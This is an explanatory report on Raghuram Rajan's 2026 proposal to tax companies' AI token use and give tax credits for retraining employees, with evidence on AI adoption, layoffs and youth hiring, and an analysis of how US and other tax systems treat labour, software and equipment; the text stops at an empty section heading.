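# Raghuram Rajan's proposal to tax corporate AI token use and reward retraining

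## What did Raghuram Rajan propose?

In 2026 the economist Raghuram Rajan proposed that governments tax companies on the artificial intelligence they use and give them tax credits for training their employees. He wants the two measures to make firms less inclined to use AI to cut staff. He named both in *The silver lining of a data-center slowdown*, a November column for Project Syndicate that the Indian business newspaper Mint carried in full. The column offers "taxes on corporate token use and credits for employee training" as examples of workable ideas that few governments have in place.

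That one sentence is all Rajan writes about either measure in the column. Nearly all of the design comes from another column, which he published in August.

Rajan is a professor of finance at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund from 2003 to 2006 and governor of the Reserve Bank of India from 2013 to 2016. In *The current development is reminiscent of the dot-com bubble*, an interview about the AI boom, Fuster and Steck (2025) recall that in 2005 he warned of a financial crisis and no one wanted to listen. Before he turned to AI, he had also written about using taxes to remedy social harms. Chicago Booth's list of his articles includes "A Fair and Simple Way to Tax Carbon Emissions", from 2019.

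A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. A common word is often one token, and a rarer word may be several. Providers count these tokens and usually bill business customers by the million, so a firm's token count is a rough measure of how much AI it uses. A token tax would add a charge to that use.

A tax credit is a reduction in the tax a firm owes. It is worth more than a deduction of the same size, which only reduces the firm's taxable profit. At a tax rate of 21%, a $1,000 deduction saves a firm $210, while a $1,000 credit saves it $1,000 if it owes at least that much.

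### One sentence in a column about data centres

In the November column, Rajan mainly argues for building data centres more slowly. He begins by contrasting AI models that are solving open problems in mathematics with his own bank, which has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer before he angrily demands a human. Most businesses are adopting AI slowly, but the AI labs have spent enormous sums on computing power to train their models and need revenue in return. As an example of the resulting push for adoption, Rajan cites Ode, a joint venture that Anthropic launched to place its engineers inside companies outside the technology sector. Once some banks have far better chatbots, the others will have to follow, and he asks how long customer-service jobs will last after that.

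Rajan says a firm in this position has two options. It can let AI take over existing jobs, which economists call displacement, or it can redesign the work and retrain its employees so that AI makes them more capable, which economists call augmentation. Displacement brings in revenue faster but results in what he calls "social carnage". Augmentation takes more time and thought but preserves jobs. He wants firms to take more responsibility for their employees' future and governments to give firms more reason to pass up the quick profit from layoffs.

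Rajan cites the tax and the credit as incentives that governments could have adopted but mostly have not, and he concludes that "Society is not ready for a large-scale AI rollout." He welcomes the pause on new data-centre approvals that many US politicians are demanding, partly because it would buy time and partly because more expensive computing would make replacing people less attractive.

News outlets emphasised different parts of Rajan's article. The Luxembourg newspaper Tageblatt ran a German version on 23 November 2026 under the headline *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* ("The case for a breathing space in data-centre construction"). NDTV Profit, an Indian business outlet, opened its report with the retraining incentive and the tax, which it described as a tax on companies' use of "AI computing resources". Rajan's own term, "token use", is narrower, because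 tokens measure only what goes into and comes out of a model in use. Computing resources could also include the chips and servers that a firm rents for other AI purposes, such as training its own model.

### The design in the August column

Project Syndicate published Rajan's column in August as "How Corporations Can Mitigate an AI Jobocalypse", according to Mint's *Taxing the tokens?*. Oman Observer's *How corporations can mitigate AI job losses* (2026) reproduces it. On 28 September, Chicago Booth Review, the magazine of Rajan's school, published an edited reprint as *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the only one of the three titles to mention the tax. The tax and the credit each take up one paragraph of the column.

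Rajan argues that the first task for any government is to find and address all the ways in which taxes bias corporations against human labour. His one example is the payroll tax, a tax on wages that funds social insurance such as state pensions. Employers pay part of it on top of the wage, and employees pay the rest out of the wage. Rajan says a US firm makes social-security contributions for every worker but not for AI. He calls a tax on the tokens a firm uses "one way to level the playing field".

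Rajan says governments would need to calculate the tax rate carefully to avoid impeding AI deployment, and could start low and raise it as they gain experience. He says payments to domestic AI providers are easy to track, but payments to foreign providers are harder. Governments would have to bring foreign providers under the tax as well, which he calls "not an insoluble problem" without saying how he would solve it.

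Rajan is more tentative about the credit, which he says "perhaps governments could consider." A firm would earn it by giving a worker additional training, and could use a third of its value in each year that the worker remains employed, even if the job is at another firm.

Rajan suggests, as an option, that a government wanting to aim the policy at firms adopting AI "could even" let them use the credit only to offset the token tax. The credit would then be worthless to a firm that used no AI, because it would owe no token tax. A heavy user of AI could reduce its token tax, perhaps to nothing, by training people who then stayed in work.

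### Why he wants it

Rajan expects AI to make some jobs redundant, make others more productive by removing drudgery, and create new ones, such as engineers who supervise the technology. He does not predict mass unemployment. AI may also help people start businesses. His example is someone who wants to sell driftwood furniture and can manage without hiring a web programmer and an accountant. He also borrows an example from the MIT economist David Autor, of a nurse practitioner who can use medical AI to diagnose and treat many more illnesses than before.

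He also expects some help from the Jevons effect, in which a cheaper way of producing something leads people to buy more of it. If AI lets firms make more for less, they can cut prices, sell more and hire. Rajan says this requires firms to adopt AI because it is more productive, not because it "costs less in taxes than human effort", and the case for the tax depends on this condition. Suppose an AI system does a job no better than an employee and costs the same before tax. A firm that switches to it still saves the payroll tax, but society produces nothing more cheaply than before. The worker loses a job, and the government loses the tax revenue that the firm saves.

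Even if job losses turn out milder than many people fear, Rajan thinks governments have to limit them for the sake of social solidarity. He wants to enlist corporations because they have the best sense of which new openings their employees could retrain for. An insurer, for example, is more likely than a ministry official to know which skills its claims department will need in two years. Since more rounds of displacement will follow the first, he thinks it is even more valuable to get firms to retrain employees periodically and keep them where they can.

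Rajan also supports a token tax because it would bring in revenue for governments that are "already cash-strapped". The retraining credit works against this aim, since every dollar firms claim reduces government revenue by a dollar. The more retraining the credit encourages, the less the two measures raise together. Rajan doesn't estimate how much the tax would raise or how much firms would claim.

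Rajan writes that it is "more important than tax incentives" for firms to acknowledge that they are fully engaged in helping their employees cope with an uncertain future. He argues that this is in the firms' own interest. As employment becomes less certain, even the best candidates may hesitate to join an employer that could fire them as soon as AI can do their work equally well. An employer with a reputation for supporting its people will have more good candidates to choose from.

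The evidence he offers on this point is thin. In continuing research with Luigi Zingales and Pietro Ramella, he finds that the share of chief executives of the 150 largest US companies who say in their shareholder letters that they care about employee development rose from around 20% in 2008 to 44% in 2023. He concedes that this may be "cheap talk". The figures measure only what chief executives write, which takes little effort, and they stop in 2023, before most large firms had to decide whether to replace anyone with AI.

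As in November, some of the press treated the tax as the main story. Business Today's *AI Jobocalypse* put it in the headline and misreported one of the statistics Rajan uses to show how early the transition still is. He cites a US Census Bureau survey in which 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees use AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. Business Today applied the 20% figure to companies with more than 20 employees.

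### How the idea developed during 2026

In March, Rajan was thinking about a different tax. He was responding to a scenario by Citrini, a small equity-research firm, in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. Free Press Journal (2026) reported his response on 16 March, and the text is available in Chicago Booth Review as *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* Akhil Rajan, a law student at Yale, also contributed to it. Raghuram Rajan thought jobs would disappear more slowly than the scenario predicted. He pointed out that automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept the job until the 1980s.

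He then described two possible futures. In one, a few dominant AI platforms charge high prices, which firms pay because AI lets them cut staff. Laid-off workers move into other work and push down wages there. In the other, many similar models compete, AI is cheap, and the public gains through lower prices. He judged the second more likely. He raised taxation only as a fallback in the first, where governments that failed to keep AI prices competitive could tax the dominant providers, their employees and their shareholders, and compensate the people harmed.

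Rajan recognized that this would be hard. A government would have to identify who was making abnormal profits from AI and support the people harmed, though past efforts to help workers who lost out to trade had gone badly. It would also have to distinguish workers displaced by technology from those whose employers were doing badly. Generous unemployment support for everyone would avoid some of these distinctions, but it would force employers to offer higher wages to draw people back to work, which would reduce job creation. He settled for modestly recommending that the safety net be improved somewhat and that businesses be encouraged to create jobs and retrain workers.

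The August design avoids most of these difficulties, although Rajan does not make this connection himself. Nobody has to identify abnormal profits, because the token tax depends on how much AI a firm uses. The training credit supports people who are in work, which avoids having to establish why a particular person lost a job. The token tax also makes sense in the competitive future that Rajan thought more likely, where there would be no monopoly profits to tax.

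Between the two, on 20 May, Rajan (2026) published *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, a column that proposed no tax. It described what could go wrong for AI companies that had borrowed heavily. Rajan wrote that massive job losses would be perhaps the most important trigger for political intervention, and that fear of a backlash might make firms reluctant to shed redundant employees outside a recession. He saw one benefit in a slower rollout, which he made the basis of his November column: firms would have more time to find uses of AI that augment labour, and governments and workers would have more time to adjust.

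Rajan's emphasis had shifted by November. In August he justified the token tax as a correction to a lopsided tax system and wanted it low enough not to impede AI deployment. In November he listed the same tax among incentives to resist layoffs, in a column that welcomes a slower and more expensive rollout. The two purposes are compatible, but they could require quite different rates. A tax that only offsets the payroll tax need not exceed what the employer would have paid on the worker's wages, while a tax meant to prevent a layoff has to be large enough to change the employer's decision.

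### What he leaves open

Rajan does not give a tax rate for the opening years or for later ones. He also does not say whether the tax would apply to the number of tokens or the amount a firm pays for them, and he does not mention firms that run a downloaded model on their own machines and receive no bill from a provider. His wording does not distinguish between uses of AI. Read literally, the proposal would tax a hospital that gives its nurses a diagnostic assistant at the same rate per token as a call centre that dismisses its staff.

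The credit is just as incomplete. Rajan does not say what share of a firm's training costs it would cover, what kinds of training would qualify, or how a tax authority would tell "additional" training from what a firm would have provided anyway. He also leaves unclear whether a firm that paid for a worker's course keeps the remaining thirds of the credit if the worker changes employers.

He also does not specify a country. His survey figures, the chief executives he mentions and his payroll-tax example are all American, but he addresses "any government", and much of the press attention came from India. His argument about a level playing field depends on how heavily a country taxes wages and how it treats software and machines that might replace workers, and both vary considerably between countries.

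## Are firms using AI to replace workers or to support them?

Rajan's proposal assumes that firms adopting AI can choose between replacing their employees and retraining them, and that most are moving slowly enough for governments to influence that choice. Surveys and payroll records from 2026 support part of this. Few employers say AI has led them to cut jobs, and most say they use it to help their staff. But the clearest warning sign concerns young people whom firms never hired, and who were therefore neither replaced nor retrained.

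### How many firms use AI

Rajan's adoption figures, 20% for small firms and 37% for large ones, come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks US businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the question originally covered only AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025 the bureau widened it to "any business function", so a firm that drafts its emails with a chatbot now counts as using AI. In early May 2026, 19.8% of businesses said they used AI.

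By early December, 25.0% of US businesses were using AI and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

A count of firms also understates how many people work at firms that use AI, because large firms are more likely to adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI questions that the Census Bureau added to the survey that winter, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one from November 2025 in which about 41% of respondents used generative AI for work.

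Most of this use is light. Nairametrics reported in *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found that fewer than 10% of adults use generative AI for work every day. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Rajan is right that adoption is shallow, though more workers already use AI than his figures suggest.

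### What employers say about job cuts

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that the count covers only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after someone leaves.

The count could also be too high, because employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Andy Challenger's outplacement firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, keeps its own count. He said in April that the money for the lost jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work, so the cuts don't necessarily show that AI can do those jobs.

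Challenger's monthly figures vary too much to closely track changes in what AI can do. IBTimes UK reported in *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) that employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The totals probably depend on a few large announcements and on which explanation employers currently favor.

The OECD's employer survey avoids some of these problems because it also covers firms that made no cuts. It questioned more than 8,000 employers, and the OECD lists eleven countries for the survey, including the United States. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of employers using AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, against 12% of those not using it. Of the AI users that made cuts, 9% said AI played a major part and 24% a minor one. Multiplying 11% by 9%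 shows that about 1% of employers using AI had made cuts in which it played a major part.

Another 39% of the AI users had taken on staff, but AI may explain little of that hiring. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that younger and more productive firms use AI more. Such firms might well have grown without it. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years.

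These averages can hide large losses in particular jobs. The Goldman economists compared occupations in the United States, Canada and France in a separate September analysis, and found that employment grew only 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly when 10% of an occupation was exposed to AI. But employment in US call centres was 39% below its earlier trend. That is a bad sign for the customer-service jobs Rajan worried about in November, although a comparison with a trend can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as firms moving calls abroad.

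### The young workers whom firms did not hire

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on who is losing out. The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

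They found no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% across the sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups but rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

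This gap came from hiring, not from firms firing young people. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Under Rajan's design, a firm earns the training credit on people it employs, so the credit would help graduates who aren't being hired only if it made employers more willing to take on beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right not to claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later decline was a return to normal. The economists answer that exposed jobs had already lost their pandemic advantage by November 2022 and then kept falling. Education is harder to account for. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference halves to 9 points once they adjust for the share of graduates in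 each occupation. Graduates may be having a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

The payroll sample also contains too many large firms to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in a national household survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The OECD (2026) sees no evidence so far that AI is responsible for the decline in young people's job prospects in its member countries, which began before ChatGPT.

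### Does employment fall only where AI replaces people?

If Rajan's distinction is sound, jobs should disappear where firms use AI to automate work and survive where they use it to assist people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts requests to the AI model Claude into those that substitute for a worker's labour and those that complement it. They compared occupations on both measures at once.

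For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation measure (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). This link weakened steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear link with young people's employment, but for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher. So the losses are associated with automation, as Rajan would expect, but the gains from complementary use are small and go to experienced workers.

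This evidence is about occupations, not employers' decisions. The index records how Claude's users work, and the firms that hired fewer graduates may have used AI differently or not at all.

In a Census Bureau survey, 66% of businesses using AI said they used it only to augment tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, and 2% of firms reported an AI-related fall in employment. About 117,000 businesses answered, but Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at around 10%. Employers may also be more comfortable reporting that AI helps their staff than that it replaces them.

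Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment if they used it in more of their functions and had invested more in changing their operations around it. Once they took those two factors into account, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link with job cuts. The bureau's questions about operational changes cover staff training, workflow adjustments and new technology. The finding about these changes is more awkward for Rajan, who treats redesigning work and training people as the way to save jobs. The correlation doesn't show that redesign causes the cuts, since a firm that already wants to shrink may reorganise for that reason, and it doesn't separate training from the other changes. But it does suggest that the 66% figure partly reflects how little most firms have done with AI so far.

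Even less evidence supports Rajan's claim that replacement brings in revenue faster. Firms with AI in many functions performed better commercially, as did firms whose workers used it for many tasks. None of these studies measures how long either approach takes to pay off.

### When one worker can do the work of several

AI that supports workers can still eliminate jobs, even when it takes over no task entirely. Suppose an insurer employs ten claims handlers and AI allows each of them to settle 25% more claims. Eight people can now do the work of ten, so the insurer needs all ten only if it has 25% more claims to settle. Faster handling does not itself produce more claims. The insurer could cut premiums to sell more policies, which would bring in more claims, but handling is only part of the cost of a policy, so premiums would not fall very far.

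The Jevons effect, one of Rajan's reasons for optimism, therefore depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. His nurse practitioner example works well because many people need more medical care than they get. But some of the nurse practitioner's patients would otherwise have seen a doctor, so part of the gain may be work that doctors lose.

His case for start-ups has a similar weakness. The owner of the driftwood-furniture business hires no programmer or accountant, and Rajan can reply that she would not have opened without AI. But an established shop could use AI to replace the accountant it already pays. New firms may also fail to replace the missing entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to be leaner and to employ more senior people.

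Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected higher sales to offset only part of the labour saved by AI. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. These changes are small, and they are forecasts.

Employees at such firms expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. The gap is a reason to be wary of taking encouragement, as Rajan does, from chief executives' letters about employee development. A better test, which he does not report, would be whether firms whose chief executives wrote about employee development later spent more on training, or kept more of their staff, than other firms.

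### How much time governments have

Rajan gives two reasons for the slow pace in his August column, as reprinted in Chicago Booth Review. Firms find it hard to fit AI into their existing work, and they don't know what it will cost them. Many large companies are running pilots and putting off decisions about hiring and firing until they know more, which, if he is right, explains some of today's calm. He expects competition to eventually force them to adopt AI more fully.

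Among employers using AI in the OECD survey, 71% thought it would have no effect on their total employment over the next year, 19% expected an increase and 9% expected a decrease, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian business report. These forecasts are weak evidence of what the same employers would do if their sales collapsed.

Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs has found that companies tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If that pattern holds, several years with few AI layoffs would not show how many to expect in the next recession. The pattern would also be a problem for Rajan's plan to start the token tax low and raise it with experience, because the tax could still be low, and have changed few decisions, when firms began cutting jobs.

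## Does the tax system favour AI over employees?

US tax law favours AI over employees, but by less than Rajan's example suggests. He points out that a firm makes social-security contributions for each worker and none for AI, but economists generally find that workers bear much of this cost through lower pay. The other large tax advantages go mainly to companies that own data centres and develop AI models, while Rajan's tax would fall on the firms that buy tokens from them.

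### What employers pay on top of wages

A US employer pays 6.2% of each worker's wage towards Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme, and 1.45% towards Medicare, which provides health insurance for older people. Employees pay the same rates, for a total of 15.3%. The Social Security tax applies only to wages up to a ceiling, which the Social Security Administration set at $184,500 for 2026. An employer owes $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, or 7.65%. On a salary of $300,000 it owes $15,789, or about 5.3%, and each further dollar of pay adds only 1.45 cents to the employer's tax.

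Employer contributions vary widely in other countries. British employers pay 15% of each employee's earnings above £5,000 a year, with no ceiling. German employers pay roughly 21% of wages up to the ceilings for each branch of social insurance. Indian employers covered by the main provident fund contribute 12% of basic pay, but at the start of 2026 this was compulsory only on the first 15,000 rupees a month. For an office worker with basic pay of 100,000 rupees a month, the compulsory contribution was therefore 1,800 rupees, or 1.8%.

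Rajan's argument is therefore stronger in Germany or Britain than in the United States, and it barely applies to well-paid office workers in India. But India does favour AI by granting a 21-year tax holiday to companies using Indian data centres, according to Sangeetha G (2026) in *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers*.

### How firms deduct wages, tokens and machines

Besides payroll tax, the comparison depends on the tax on profits, which firms pay after deducting their costs. A US firm deducts wages and its share of the payroll tax in full in the year it pays them. It deducts purchased tokens the same way, as a running cost like electricity. The tax on profits therefore gives a firm no reason to prefer tokens to staff.

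Servers and software licences last for several years, and tax law has traditionally made firms spread the deduction for their cost over a similar period. Expensing lets a firm deduct the whole cost at once. The total deduction is the same either way, but firms prefer to get the tax saving sooner.

From 2018 to 2022, Congress let firms deduct the full cost of equipment and purchased software immediately (100% expensing), then began to phase this out. The share they could deduct immediately had fallen to 40% in 2025 and would have reached zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored 100% expensing permanently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The act also let firms deduct research costs immediately again, including the cost of developing their own software. Since 2022, firms had had to spread those costs over five years.

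Expensing can prevent the corporate tax from reducing a firm's rate of return. Suppose a firm spends $100 on a server that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. At the 21% corporate rate, the immediate deduction saves $21 in tax, so the firm has put in $79. It pays 21% tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is 10% more than $79. It would also have earned 10% without any tax, because the government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the proceeds.

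Firms could already deduct wages immediately, so letting them expense servers removes a disadvantage that servers used to have. Expensing alone does not favour servers over employees under the tax on profits. The tax system starts to subsidise machines when firms can also deduct the interest on money they borrow to buy them, or claim a credit on top.

### Effective tax rates after the 2025 act

Economists combine these rules in the marginal effective tax rate, the share of the return on a new investment that goes in tax over the investment's life. They calculate it for an investment that only just breaks even, because a tax change can decide whether such an investment goes ahead. The formula is (ρ − s) / ρ, where ρ is the return the investment must earn before tax and s is the return savers require after tax. If savers require 4% and the investment must earn 5% to provide it, the rate is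 20%. A negative rate means the tax system subsidises the investment.

The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) estimates that the marginal effective corporate tax rate is 3.3% for equipment and −14.6% for intangible assets, which include software and research. These rates apply under the 2025 act to companies with a typical mix of debt and shareholders' money.

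| Corporate investment | Previous law, 2025 | Under the 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| All intangible assets | −5.4% | −14.6% |
| Staff skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

The average tax rate on intangibles is lower because research qualifies for a tax credit as well as expensing. An AI developer gets that subsidy on its research and the low equipment rate on its servers. If it borrows to buy the servers, the rate on them falls to −21.2%. The building that houses them probably gets less favourable treatment, since the act's new expensing for structures covers only those used to make or refine physical goods.

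A bank that buys tokens doesn't directly receive the tax savings from expensing, which go to its AI provider. The bank benefits only if competition forces the provider to pass those savings on in lower prices. A token tax could recover some of the savings, but it would charge the bank for an advantage that Congress gave the provider. Changing the depreciation rules would be a more direct way to undo expensing.

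Under the previous law, firms could already deduct training costs immediately, so the effective tax rate on training was about 18 percentage points lower than the rate on prepackaged software. The 2025 act eliminated that advantage without changing the tax treatment of training. Rajan's training credit would restore some of it.

These changes probably have only a modest effect on how much firms invest. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the act's expensing rules lowered the cost of using capital by 2.3%, enough to raise business investment by about 1.4%.

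### How many jobs does the tax system cost?

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) make the best-known attempt to measure the bias. They model production as a list of tasks, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Firms automate these tasks, starting with the ones that suit machines best, and stop where a worker costs the same as a machine. A tax on labour moves that point, so firms automate some tasks that people would do more cheaply without the tax.

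The economists call automating those last few tasks "so-so automation". Rajan wants to avoid this case, in which a firm replaces a worker to save tax and gains almost no productivity. Preventing it keeps people employed with very little loss of output.

Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5%. They added income tax of about 10% to both halves of the payroll tax, then adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which they assumed workers value at 65 cents per dollar the employer spends. The rate rises to 33.5% if it includes the welfare payments that people lose when they take a job. The employer contribution that Rajan cites accounts for less than a third of the 25.5% rate.

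For capital, they combined the taxes that companies and their investors pay with the value of depreciation deductions. The effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation accounted for about half of the fall up to the 2010s.

They then calculated which tax rates would be best for the economy as a whole while raising the same revenue, and found rates of 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02%. It would raise welfare by much less, the equivalent of a 0.38% increase in consumption, partly because people who work more give up free time. The employment figure includes the effect of lower labour taxes on people's willingness to work, so it is not a count of jobs lost to machines.

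The economists regard a tax on automation as a second-best policy. In their model, there is no reason to tax automation if governments set the taxes on labour and capital correctly. If those taxes can't change, an automation tax of 10.15% would raise employment by 1.14% and reduce output by 0.10%. Acemoglu told Brookings, for *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), that an advantage of removing the tax distortions is that the private sector would still make the decisions about automation.

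Their automation tax also differs from a token tax because it applies only to tasks in which people still have an advantage. A tax on every token would fall on tasks that machines do far better as well. The model therefore supports Rajan's diagnosis more than his remedy.

The research gives Rajan more support on training. When Acemoglu and colleagues let workers in their model invest in skills, the best tax rate on labour fell further, to 16.90%, because taxing wages also discourages people from learning. The employment gain from switching to the best rates rose to 5.73%.

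### How solid are these estimates?

The results depend heavily on how much the supply of capital and labour responds to the after-tax reward, because a government raises money with the least damage by taxing whatever responds least. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the reward increases the supply of capital by 0.65% and of labour by 0.7%. Zwick (2020), the discussant at their conference, writes in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"* that he was surprised the two were so close, because most economists think capital responds more. He cites one study with estimates for capital of between 6% and 14%. Responses that large would sharply reduce the best tax on capital and remove much of the measured bias.

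Zwick also objected that the model allows for flaws in labour markets but assumes that capital markets work well. In a test in the published paper, giving both markets an equal flaw roughly halves the gains from reform.

His third objection concerns expensing, which changes when a firm takes its deductions but not their total. The benefit is therefore small when interest rates are low, as they were in 2020. Rates have risen since, so the same rule is now worth more.

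According to Zwick, when Congress made depreciation more generous, firms that bought more equipment as a result also increased their total wage bill, and employment in the affected areas stayed the same or rose. One study found that such firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. These findings are consistent with the model, which also predicts that cutting capital taxes adds some jobs, but they count against the idea that cheaper machines must reduce employment overall. This evidence predates generative AI, which can do some of the work of the skilled employees who gained from earlier equipment.

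More recent work updates only parts of the comparison. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 figures suggest that the tax on capital has fallen further while payroll-tax rates have stayed the same, although its method differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues, who used the taxes companies actually paid rather than the official rate. In their survey of the field, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Faivre and Cen trace the debate to earlier proposals for robot taxes and observe that AI is harder to tax than a physical machine because it is intangible, mobile and embedded in other services. Firms also buy and depreciate robots, so the older estimates for equipment are of little use for a firm that rents its AI by the token.

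### Who really pays the payroll tax?

For that firm, the payroll tax is the main remaining difference, but the employer may not bear its cost. Suppose a firm is willing to spend $60,000 on an employee. It can offer a salary of $55,736 and pay $4,264 in payroll tax. If there were no payroll tax and competition for staff pushed the salary up to $60,000, the employee would cost the firm the same. In that case, the tax reduces the worker's pay without giving the firm any more reason to choose a machine.

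The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear employers' payroll taxes through lower wages when it estimates who bears federal taxes. Gruber (1997), in *The Incidence of Payroll Taxation*, found the same in Chile, where employers' payroll taxes fell steeply in the early 1980s. Wages rose by the full amount of the cut, and employment did not change.

Sweden provides a counterexample. The government cut employers' payroll tax for young workers from 31% to about 15%. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) found no rise in those workers' pay relative to slightly older colleagues, but youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Employers may find it awkward to pay people differently for the same work because of their age, so a tax cut for one age group can lower the cost of hiring that group. Employers also bear the tax where a minimum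 wage stops them from reducing pay. Rajan's argument is most convincing in these cases, and the Swedish tax cut applied to the same age group that US firms have been hiring less in jobs exposed to AI.

Workers also receive benefits in return for payroll taxes. US workers earn pension and disability rights with their contributions, and much of an Indian worker's provident-fund money goes into an account in the worker's own name. To the extent that workers value these benefits, the contribution is closer to deferred pay than to a tax. Acemoglu and colleagues count the whole 15.3% as a tax. If workers valued their social insurance at half of what it costs, the rate on labour would fall from 25.5% to about 18%. That is close to the optimal rate in the model, though still far above the rate on equipment or software.

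### Cutting the payroll tax instead

If the problem is that employers pay tax on workers and not on AI, a government could also reduce the tax on workers. Acemoglu and colleagues compared this with the capital tax cuts Congress made between 2000 and the mid-2010s. In their model, those cuts raised employment by 1.01% and lost $162,851 in revenue per job. Spending the same money on cutting the labour tax from 25.5% to 21.09%, for example through the payroll tax, would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job.

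The gap between these two costs may be overstated. Governments later recover much of the revenue they lose through expensing, because firms have no deductions left to take. Brosy makes this point about the 2025 act in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. This lowers the true cost of expensing, and therefore the cost per job.

Even so, a payroll-tax cut would be very expensive. US payroll taxes bring in about $1.7 trillion a year, or roughly $110 billion per percentage point, so the model's 4.4-point cut would cost close to $500 billion a year. By comparison, official estimates reported by Brosy put the cost of permanent expensing for equipment at $363 billion over ten years. Congress would also have to replace the lost revenue in the Social Security and Medicare trust funds or reduce benefits. A cut limited to young workers, as in Sweden, would cost much less.

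This expense helps explain why Rajan, who describes governments as short of cash, would rather tax AI. But a token tax that only matched the employer's payroll tax would be 7.65% of what firms spend on tokens. At that rate, US firms would have to spend about $1.4 trillion a year on tokens for the tax to pay for a payroll-tax cut of one percentage point.

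## What would a token tax be charged on, and who would collect it?

A token tax would be most workable as a percentage of what a firm pays for AI. A fixed sum per token would barely affect the price of the most expensive models but could multiply the price of the cheapest. Providers could add a percentage tax to their invoices, and customers could pay it on purchases from abroad. But firms have no token bill to tax if they run a model on their own machines or get AI as part of another product. Even if the tax covered those firms, it would currently raise very little compared with the payroll tax.

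### What could governments tax?

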